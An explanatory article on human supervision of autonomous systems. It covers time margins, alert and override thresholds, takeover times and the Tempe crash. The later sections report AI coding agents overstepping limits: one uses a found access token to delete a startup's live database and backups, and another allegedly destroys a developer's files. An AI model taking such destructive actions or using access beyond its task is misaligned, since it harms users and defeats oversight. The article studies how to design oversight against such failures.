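# Alerts and override thresholds in human supervision of autonomous systems: how monitoring stays preventive

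## What it means to supervise a system that acts on its own

Autonomous systems act without waiting for human approval. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, a controller in a chemical plant opens and closes valves, and a trading program places orders. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, now do so too; OpenAI's test agents were behind an intrusion in July 2026. Organisations often assign a person to watch such a system and stop it or change what it does if they notice trouble, an arrangement called "human on the loop". Its appeal as a safeguard rests on the person stepping in before the harm. That depends heavily on time, because the alert, the human decision and the stop command must all happen before the trouble becomes irreversible, which can take seconds, minutes or days.

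### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, acts, and takes in the result. A person is in the loop when the system waits for their approval before it acts, as when a car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm. A person is on the loop when the system acts without waiting for approval but the person can intervene. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes lift doors that close by themselves and an operator who presses the "door open" button on seeing a passenger coming. A person is out of the loop when they have no control over what happens. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) gives the example of someone who fills the coffee maker, sets the timer and goes to bed.

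Barshi, who studies pilots and air traffic controllers at NASA, also describes what supervising the coffee maker through the night would require. The machine would have to show its current state, and its supervisor would have to know the sequence of states well enough to predict the next change. The supervisor might set an alarm to wake up just before it. Barshi reserves "in the loop" for direct manual control, such as driving a manual car through rush hour, but the approval sense of the term is the useful one for systems that act on their own.

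*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a causal test to distinguish a person "in the loop" from a person "on the loop", since the prepositions are a poor guide to what the person contributes. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process produces no output without their contribution. A person on the loop is corrective. The system produces outputs by default, and the person can prevent, modify or override an output but isn't needed to produce it. The paper compares the two roles to a gate and a switch.

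The line between approving an action and vetoing it falls in the middle of a well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the person is asleep or on the phone, nothing happens at level 5 but the action goes through at level 6, so only the supervisor with a veto has a deadline.

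One person can hold several of these roles in the same machine, so whether a human is on the loop has to be judged separately for each function. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes (in the loop), picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. A person who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand still has some influence over that braking, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory.

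Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee oversight. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything has the formal power to block actions but is not overseeing the system. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux interpret as requiring an on-the-loop role filled by someone prepared for it and able to intervene.

By the causal test, a supervisor who watches all day and rightly does nothing has made no difference to any output. Baum and Laux answer that the watching still counts, because the supervisor would have stopped a defective output. That is true only if the supervisor could have noticed the defect, decided what to do and acted in time.

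### Sheridan and Bainbridge

Engineers have long studied this role under the name "supervisory control". Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew the term in 1967 from an analogy with a boss who gives staff general directions and gets back summaries. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, traces how control of remotely operated robots moved from hands-on operation to one person supervising several machines through computers. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience to plan better.

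The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary remainder, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore detect problems, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms fail.

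Taking over is also hard. Manual skill fades without use, and a takeover tends to come when the process is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor summoned by an alarm has no time to do this and must act on minimal information. Bainbridge was writing about process plants and flight decks with the screens and alarms of the early 1980s, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a large group of computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, still lists long passive monitoring among the tasks for which people are poorly suited.

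### The timeline of one intervention

Suppose a pump filling a storage tank fails to switch off at the usual level. The anomaly is the first departure from acceptable behaviour that someone could in principle observe, in this case the liquid passing the shut-off mark. Detection happens when a sensor registers the anomaly, and notification when the alarm reaches the operator. The operator then has to understand whether the tank is overfilling or the sensor is faulty, decide what to do, and act by pressing the button that closes the inlet valve. The system responds as the valve closes. The point of no return is the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. The tank spills if the valve is still open when the liquid reaches the rim.

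Three quantities describe the case:

- available time = the time from the anomaly to the point of no return
- required time = detection + notification + understanding + decision + action + system response
- time margin = available time − required time

Supervision is preventive in a given case only if the margin is positive, meaning that the operator's intervention takes effect before the harm occurs. In an invented example, a tank takes 60 seconds to fill from the shut-off mark to the rim. One operator notices the alarm at once, while another misses it and catches the repeat ten seconds later, which leaves the second operator ten seconds less to prevent an overflow.

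| Step | Time it takes | Clock if the operator notices the first alarm | Clock if the operator misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | – | 0 s | 0 s |
| Detection | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Notification | 5 s (15 s if missed) | 10 s | 20 s |
| Understanding | 20 s | 30 s | 40 s |
| Decision | 10 s | 40 s | 50 s |
| Action | 5 s | 45 s | 55 s |
| System response | 10 s | 55 s | 65 s |
| Point of no return | – | 60 s | 60 s |
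| Time margin | – | +5 s | −5 s |

In the bad run, the operator makes the right decision and presses the right button at 55 seconds, before the tank spills. It still spills because the valve takes ten seconds to close. A log of button presses would show an intervention before the spill, so the run could easily be mistaken for a success.

Two mistakes can distort the margin. Starting the clock at the alarm instead of the anomaly makes the margin look too large, because it leaves out the ten seconds of detection and notification. The second mistake makes the margin look too small. The required time already includes the valve's ten seconds of travel, so the point of no return has to be the moment by which the valve must be shut. Setting it at 50 seconds, the last useful moment to press the button, subtracts those ten seconds twice.

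Outsiders tend to forget the detection step, perhaps because nobody is doing anything yet. Gaube and colleagues note that the delay between a cue and the possible failure limits what a timely intervention can achieve, and that hidden or late cues make monitoring worse. Bainbridge described an especially bad case, in which an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that no trend shows on the instruments until the process is beyond control. To address this, Bainbridge proposed having the automatic system also monitor its own variables for unusual movement.

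In practice, these times vary. The 20 seconds for understanding might be five for a practised operator and several minutes for one who has just come back from lunch, so the time people take has to be measured. Even with an average margin of five seconds, a spill can still occur in a good share of cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has funded work on how to estimate the probability that an operator needs more time than is available before undesired consequences occur. A claim that supervision is preventive should likewise state the share of cases in which the intervention takes effect before the point of no return.

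The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a method for analysing human failures that breaks an operator's task into much the same steps: detection, understanding, decision-making and carrying out the action. It adds coordination between teams, which the tank example leaves out. If the person who gets the alert must phone someone with the authority to stop the system, the required time includes that call.

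Some failures happen too fast for a human supervisor to stop. Bainbridge's rule of thumb was that manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that a process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

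### The alert threshold and the override threshold

Notifying a person and stopping the system call for different amounts of evidence. The alert threshold is the level of evidence at which the system notifies a person. The override threshold is the level of evidence, or the length of silence, at which a person or an automatic device stops or replaces the system's action. A false override halts production, while a false alert only takes a little of someone's attention. Some systems cannot simply be halted. As Bainbridge noted, an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised.

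By the early 1980s, nuclear power plants divided the response to failures between automatic systems and human operators. Sheridan and Hennessy describe how extreme abnormalities electronically triggered emergency systems that inserted boron rods and injected coolant at high pressure. Operators then took follow-up actions. They handled less threatening failures entirely themselves.

The gap between the alert threshold and the override threshold determines how much time the operator has to act. If the two coincide, the operator learns of the problem only when the automatic stop triggers. If the override threshold is set so late that the stop takes effect after harm can no longer be prevented, the operator has no backup.

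A fallback, meaning what the system does by itself when no person responds in time, needs its own design, and the kind of trigger matters too. Suppose the tank has a timer that shuts the valve if nobody acknowledges the alarm within 30 seconds. The timer protects the tank when the control room is empty, but it would not have helped in the bad run above, because the operator acknowledged the alarm at 20 seconds and was then too slow. A second level mark, placed so that the valve starts to close by 50 seconds at the latest, would have saved the tank in that run.

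### Preventive and retrospective supervision

An intervention that comes after the point of no return may still be worth making. Closing the valve at 65 seconds limits the spill to five seconds, when it might have become a flood. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. By that measure the late operator did some good, but did not prevent the spill. Supervision that finds, limits or explains harm after the point of no return is retrospective.

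Much of the supervision of autonomous systems is retrospective by design. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts, changes or overrides a single output before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews many cases and then recalibrates, retrains or redesigns the system to prevent future harm. They also include a compliance layer, which enforces regulations and contracts. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is exercising real-time oversight. A designer who monitors the same tool for a slow decline in accuracy and eventually retrains it is exercising systemic oversight. In air traffic control, a controller rejects a bad route recommendation immediately, while engineers and developers study logs and replayed incidents to find out why the software made it.

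Baum and Laux distinguish the kinds of review by whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect. The frequency of the review does not determine its kind. If a bank holds each day's payments until a clerk has checked them in the evening, the clerk can still stop a bad one. If the bank sends payments immediately, the clerk cannot stop any of them, even by checking the list within an hour.

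For some harms, retrospective review is the only kind of review that works. Unfair treatment of a group of job applicants, for example, may become visible only across a thousand decisions. Review also shows where repair is needed and supplies what Sheridan and Hennessy called learning, the slow outer loop that feeds back into planning. It can also prevent later cases if the fix arrives before they occur. If a fault recurs every week and the fix takes a month, the fault will affect about four more people before it is fixed.

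Reviewing a system's actions afterward can prevent later errors only if the findings reach the system. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, after the students had read the answers. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it change the assistant, so it went into the model only once, and the tutors stayed unsure whether their interventions mattered. The study is weak evidence about retrospective review in general, because it covered one course with eight reviewers and feedback was deliberately slow to reach the model. But it does show that people can review a system carefully and regularly while the system changes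 very little.

Problems arise when an organisation counts this work as prevention. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. If a fraud desk flags a hundred bad transfers a month, but ninety of them only after the money can no longer be recovered, it has prevented at most ten losses. The other ninety flags may lead to arrests and a better filter next month, so they are still worth raising, but a manager who reads "100 frauds caught" will think customers are far safer than they are.

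## Measuring how much time there is before harm

A supervisor may have an hour to prevent one failure in a machine but only a second to prevent another, so engineers work out the available time separately for each way the system can fail. For each failure, they mark the first observable sign and the point after which it can no longer be prevented. The time between the two varies from one occasion to the next, so they record the full distribution, including how often the time is very short.

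A few cautious assumptions are sometimes enough to calculate the time before harm. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* describes an uncaged robot that must stop before anyone walks into it. Machine safety standards generally assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. If a sensor detects a person 3.2 metres from the robot's reach, the robot has two seconds to stop, or less if its arm is swinging towards the person or the person is running.

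### Process safety time

Engineers in chemical plants and refineries call a closely related quantity the "process safety time". *Process Safety Time*, a short entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it, following an international standard, as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. EEMUA adds that the safety system should respond quickly enough even in the worst case.

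This definition measures time from the failure, which may happen long before anyone can notice it. Suppose a tank fills at 1% of its height a minute, and a switch should stop the pump at 80%. If the switch burns out when the tank is half full, the process safety time is the 50 minutes until the tank overflows. For the first 30 minutes, though, the tank appears to be filling normally. The first visible sign of the failure is the level passing 80%, which leaves an available time of 20 minutes. If the alarm doesn't sound until 88%, the operator has only 12 minutes.

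Engineers often confuse these time intervals. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee that maintains the safety standard for process plants complained that people often misuse the term "process safety time". The committee was adding a new term, "maximum equipment response time", because "process safety time" didn't help enough in deciding how fast equipment must respond.

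Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start the clock at the alarm. They pick the measurement most closely tied to the hazard, such as a level or a pressure, and calculate:

- time from alarm to hazard = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

Running the formula backwards gives the highest level at which the alarm can sound in time. If the operator needs 10 minutes to respond and the valve takes 2 to close, the tank keeps filling for 12 minutes after the alarm. At 1% a minute, the level rises by 12%, so the alarm must sound by 88%. At 3% a minute, it rises by 36%, so the alarm must sound by 64%. If the alarm were still set at 88% during the faster fill, the tank would start to overflow four minutes after it sounded and would spill about a quarter of a tankful in the eight minutes before the valve closed.

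Fuel depots follow the same logic. An American guideline for storage tanks, API 2350, requires an alarm at a "high-high" level below the rim. It requires none at "critical high", where the tank overflows, because an alarm there would be too late, as APG Sensors' *Response Time To Tank Level Alarms* points out. Reaching that level triggers the spill response instead, according to Processing Magazine's *Tank Overfill 'Levels of Concern' and Recommended Actions*.

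Real processes rarely change at a constant rate, so Akintoye and Harrow check the formula against a simulation of each failure. They often don't know exactly when a vessel will burst, so they use its design limit as the point of no return, which errs on the early side. In a design for a plant that makes the chemical para-xylene, they simulated the loss of cooling to a gas compressor. The temperature rose from its normal 62°C past the alarm at 80°C to the limit of 120°C. They also simulated rising pressure in the main column and a falling liquid level at its base.

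In all three cases, the time from alarm to limit was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as a minimum for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms could not count as a layer of protection. An operator might still have caught some of these failures, but the plant could not rely on that for safety.

Time before harm is useful only if someone notices the warning sign. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a faulty level sensor kept the high-level alarm from sounding, and a separate safety switch failed to cut off the flow. The petrol tank overfilled for about forty minutes, according to EHS Journal's *Buncefield Process Safety Report*, and the site exploded. The first observable sign therefore has to be one that a working instrument or a person on site would detect.

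### Why the fast cases matter more than the average

The average time between alarm and overflow can look safe even when the tank overflows regularly. Suppose the tank fills by 1% of its capacity a minute in nine out of ten overfills and by 3% in the tenth, and the alarm sounds when the tank is 85% full. The slow overfills leave 15 minutes to respond and the fast ones leave 5, for an average of 14. The operator and the valve need 12 minutes, so the average leaves two minutes to spare, but every fast overfill still ends in a spill.

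The required time also varies. If the operator and the valve take 10 minutes in four cases out of five and 16 minutes in the fifth, regardless of how fast the tank is filling, the average required time falls to 11.2 minutes and the average margin rises to 2.8 minutes. But the tank now spills in all of the fast overfills and a fifth of the slow ones, or 28% of overfills overall.

Analysts of nuclear power plants face the same problem. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single figure for the time a crew needs, or for the time available, can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. They start from the times that crews took in simulated accidents and adjust the distribution for conditions that affect performance. They then combine this with a distribution of the time available to get the probability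 that time runs out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's model then adds the probability that the crew makes a mistake in its thinking.

Ordinary records can miss the fast cases. If one fill in twenty is fast, a record of fifty fills still has about an 8% chance of containing none. Fast fills may also be more common among failures than in normal operation, for instance if the usual fault is a pump stuck at full power. It therefore makes sense to calculate the shortest possible time from the pump's maximum flow as well as looking at past fills.

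### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's software was driving at about 45 mph, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

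| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | – | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to "other" and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and between standing still and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
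| 2.6 | Changes the label to "bicycle"; soon predicts travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes the label to "other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes the label to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| about 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
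| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber's self-driving software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but took 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her previous positions and predicted her path as if it had just detected her. It also did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

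Uber had added the one-second suppression of braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator got no alert when that second began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound the alert and slow the car gently. In an emergency like this one, the alert therefore came only once the car could no longer avoid the collision within those limits.

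At that speed, the car covered about 12 feet in the 0.2 seconds between the alert and the impact, which was too little time for anyone to use the alert to save the pedestrian. Earlier on the same trip, the operator had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

An operator watching the road would have had much longer to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site, with the pedestrian in plain view under the streetlights. Brake tests showed it could stop in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped in time if hard braking had begun within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. These figures are cautious because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds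 to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The actual operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. There were two to four seconds in which to act, but Uber relied on its operators being alert enough to use them and rarely checked that they were.

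Better software could have warned the operator earlier. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. In Uber's simulation of its later software, the car recognised the danger 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time. Both companies had an interest in the result, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but both figures are much longer than the 0.2 seconds of warning the operator got.

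### A database deleted in nine seconds

Supervisors can have even less time to intervene with software than with a car. In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command wiped the database and the backups stored with it, causing a 30-hour outage.

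Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's interface for programs carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. A person deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

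A supervisor watching the agent's every step might have noticed it pick up a token that its task did not call for, but would then have had seconds at most to stop it. A confirmation step would have made the agent wait, but Railway's interface did not have one, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

Railway later recovered the data. It keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The deletion was the point of no return for the outage, but the data could still be saved days later. A list of failures needs a separate entry for each kind of harm, or a successful recovery will make the supervision look better than it was.

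Some damage builds up gradually. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, destroyed a developer's files. If the agent deleted them at a steady pace, about 470 a second, stopping it after a minute would have saved about 20,000. For failures like this, engineers can record how much damage builds up by the time a stop takes effect, since each file has its own point of no return.

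### Ways to lengthen the available time

When there is too little time for a person to respond, designers can sometimes slow the harm down. After the Tempe crash, Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car takes 6.6 seconds to cover the 243 feet from the curve to the crash site and about 1.2 seconds to stop. By the NTSB's method, the driver would have more than five seconds to start braking instead of about two. The drawback is that testing is slower and engineers learn less about how the car behaves on faster roads.

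Rate limits do the same for pumps and software. Slowing the pump from 3% to 1% a minute allows the alarm to stay at 88%, but filling the tank takes three times as long. A limit of ten deletions a minute would stretch the loss of 48,000 files from 103 seconds to 80 hours. It would also delay anyone with a good reason to delete that many files, and it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost everything to one command.

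In a staged release, a company gives a new version of its software to perhaps 1% of users and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Each stage has to last longer than a fault takes to appear. If a billing error first appears on a monthly statement, a one-week trial will miss it. Small groups also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has only about a one in ten chance of appearing among 1,000 users. The first users bear whatever harm there is, and everyone else waits longer for improvements, including urgent security fixes.

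A delayed commit holds an action for a fixed time before carrying it out, so that someone can cancel it. A bank might hold large transfers for an hour, but this also delays every honest transfer. Some actions, such as an emergency payment, may go through too late to be useful. An agent also has to wait if its next step depends on the result of the delayed one. Railway has a stricter version for changes to a customer's project, which take effect only when someone reviews and deploys them. If that person is away, the work waits until they return.

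Recoverable deletion removes something from use but keeps a copy for a while. Railway now applies its 48-hour window to commands from programs as well. Abdelwahab describes the general aim as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. The window has to cover every route to the data, since the agent's command bypassed the window that applied on the website. Someone also has to notice a mistaken deletion before the window closes, and one made at six on Friday evening becomes permanent at six on Sunday evening. Keeping copies takes up storage and is a nuisance when the data ought to disappear, such as a customer's private records. Recoverable deletion also doesn't prevent the outage, because the service loses its database immediately.

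Spending caps limit the size of a loss, which makes a late response less costly. If an agent rents computers at $10 a minute, a $600 cap stops it after an hour even if the supervisor is asleep. The cap would also stop a legitimate job partway through, and someone would have to be available to raise it. The cap can't take effect until the billing total updates, so if the provider updates it once an hour, the agent can overshoot by up to $600.

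## Measuring how long a person needs to respond

Once engineers know how much time there is before harm occurs, they need to know how much of it the supervisor will take to respond. A person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. When a self-driving car asks its driver to take over, noticing ends when the driver looks up from a phone, and understanding ends when the driver has made sense of the traffic. Both are hard to observe because they happen largely in the driver's head, so most research instead times the first touch of the brake or turn of the wheel, which the car's sensors record to a fraction of a second. This measure doesn't account for whether the response was a good one, so a driver who wrenches the wheel after one second counts as very quick even if the car then leaves the road.

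### Takeover times in automated cars

Driving researchers call the time a driver takes to resume control the "takeover time". *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Researchers timed drivers from when the car asked them to take over, or when a danger appeared on the road, until they braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72.

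Holding a phone or another device beforehand added an average of 1.33 seconds to drivers' response times, while looking at something hands-free added only 0.29. Drivers also responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. Repeating the same test can therefore underestimate how long a supervisor will need in a first real emergency, which will be more like the first trial.

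Drivers also took longer to respond when they had more time. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, listed in the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), drivers with 3 seconds to respond took 2.07 seconds on average, and drivers with 11 seconds took 3.47. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare check their mirrors and settle into their seat before taking over. A driver who responds slowly in a relaxed test may therefore have been able to respond faster. Several of the pooled studies also found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard, so a fast response in an emergency doesn't show that the driver was ready.

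In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control without any time pressure. Twenty-six drivers in a simulated car, travelling at 70 mph on a motorway, either read a newspaper or watched the system, and took back control when prompted. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more.

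Some of those 25.7 seconds were probably voluntary, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast a frightened driver could act. It is more useful for planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway. Eriksson warned that allowing only seven seconds for these could make drivers swerve or brake harshly unnecessarily. Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range of response times, because a limit based on the mean or median leaves out the slower drivers.

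Times measured in simulators may also be wrong. The published version of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with average times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most of these averages are shorter than the simulator times, but the drivers and situations also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the simulator.

### Recovery after the first movement

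Liang and colleagues distinguish the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel from the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers often treat either moment as the end of a takeover, and they usually define deliberate input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time drivers take to get their hands back on the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex, so it is a poor guide to whether they understand what is happening.

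Liang and colleagues propose a measure called the "takeover buffer", which is the time the car allows minus the takeover time. It resembles the time margin, but the takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, before the driver has dealt with the danger. A driver can therefore have a few seconds of buffer left and still crash, if the car cannot stop in the distance that remains.

Some engineers also count the time a driver needs to complete the manoeuvre after reacting. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* describes a design that adds together the times needed to react, take hold of the controls and steady the car. If the total exceeds the time available, the car strengthens its warning and starts braking or steering to safety by itself.

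*Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study of how 15 drivers responded to an emergency takeover request. The drivers hardly steered in the first second, then steered too much from about two to six seconds. The car settled down only after that. Signals from their arm muscles took longer to steady, about 6 to 7 seconds for skilled drivers and 9 to 11 for novices.

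The drivers also began to steer before they had finished looking around, novices by 2.5 to 3.5 seconds and skilled drivers by 1 to 1.5 seconds. These figures are rough because the study had only 15 drivers and the researchers inferred the drivers' understanding from their eye movements. Still, they suggest that the steps of a response overlap and that the first movement may be partly a guess. Timing the whole response is therefore safer than timing each step separately and adding up the results.

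Recovery takes time on real roads too. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) used video and car sensor data to examine 6,206 takeovers in cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road. The driver of such a car is a human on the loop. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off.

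In 78.5% of those cases, the danger increased after the switch. The time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, fell lower in the next five seconds than in the five before. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved once the car had stopped closing in, or had regained its earlier time to collision, for at least a second. They estimated that half of the conflicts took more than 2.1 seconds to resolve and that about a quarter were still unresolved after five.

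Some of this delay is unavoidable because brakes take time to slow a car. The automation might also have done worse if the driver had left it alone. The full response took longer than the figures show, because the clock started only when the automation switched off, after drivers had noticed the problem and decided to step in.

### Taking over a ship

A person who is away from the controls can need minutes rather than seconds to respond. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 ship's captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. For the captain, it is as if the ship has been running by itself, and the captain must now get to the bridge, find out what is wrong and take charge. The researchers wanted to learn what to expect of crews on future autonomous ships, who might be resting in their cabins when an alert sounds.

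The captains estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes. More experienced captains did not report shorter times. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency. A ship doing 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles in that time.

When the captains recalled their most stressful emergency, they estimated that they took 3.1 minutes on average to respond and had 8.1 minutes available. The response estimates covered only the time until they were ready to make decisions, so the remaining five minutes still had to cover turning or slowing the ship. Nobody timed the responses, and the captains were sometimes recalling events from long ago.

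A remote operator already at a console would not have to walk to the bridge. An engineer on call for a software system is closer to the captain's position, because their response time includes waking up, finding a laptop and logging in.

The studies of cars and ships measured different stretches of the response, so their results are not directly comparable:

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
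|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Takeover request or danger on the road | Driver first brakes, steers or presses a button | 2.72 s on average |
| Eriksson and Stanton | Takeover request with no time pressure | Driver resumes control | 1.9 to 25.7 s |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) | Emergency takeover request | Driver's arm muscles settle | About 6 to 11 s |
| Wang and Zhou | Automation switches off | Conflict with the vehicle ahead ends | Median 2.1 s; about a quarter over 5 s |
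| Wróbel and colleagues | Call to the captain | Captain is ready to decide | 2.9 min on average in emergencies |

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been watching a system often respond more slowly than people who have been operating it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made route decisions in a car navigation task with different amounts of help from a computer program. At one extreme they did everything themselves, and at the other the program made and carried out the decisions. In between, the program offered advice or left the person some say in the decision. Then the program failed, and participants had to decide without it.

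Participants took longer to decide after working with full automation than after working by hand. They knew the basic facts of the situation just as well, but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because participants had been passively following the program instead of working things out for themselves. The loss of understanding was smaller when people kept some part in the decisions.

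This suggests that giving a supervisor more data may do little to speed up the response if the slow part is working out what the data mean. It also affects how to test response time. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got a request every 30 to 45 seconds, so they had little chance to lose track of the road. A supervisor who has watched a system work perfectly for six hours might take longer, even without the lapses of attention that come with long shifts. A test of that supervisor has to begin after a long quiet spell and come as a surprise.

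Sometimes the supervisor never notices the problem. Barshi gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, whose pilots probably did not realise that the autopilot was still holding a fixed heading instead of following their planned route. The plane strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. The pilots had hours to correct the course, and the correction would have been simple.

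### Why the median is not enough

Suppose a company tests how long its supervisors take to stop a runaway machine, measured from the anomaly to the moment the machine halts. Half of the responses take 20 seconds or less, and 95% take 70 seconds or less. If the machine does irreversible damage after 45 seconds, more than one response in twenty comes too late, even though the median response leaves 25 seconds to spare. The failures include the 5% of responses that take longer than 70 seconds and those that take between 45 and 70 seconds.

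How much more depends on the shape of the distribution. Response times usually have a long tail of slow cases, and a common way to model this is to assume that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. For this company:

- spread of the logarithms = ln(70 ÷ 20) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.76
- distance from the median to the deadline = ln(45 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.06 standard deviations
- share of responses that miss the deadline ≈ 14%

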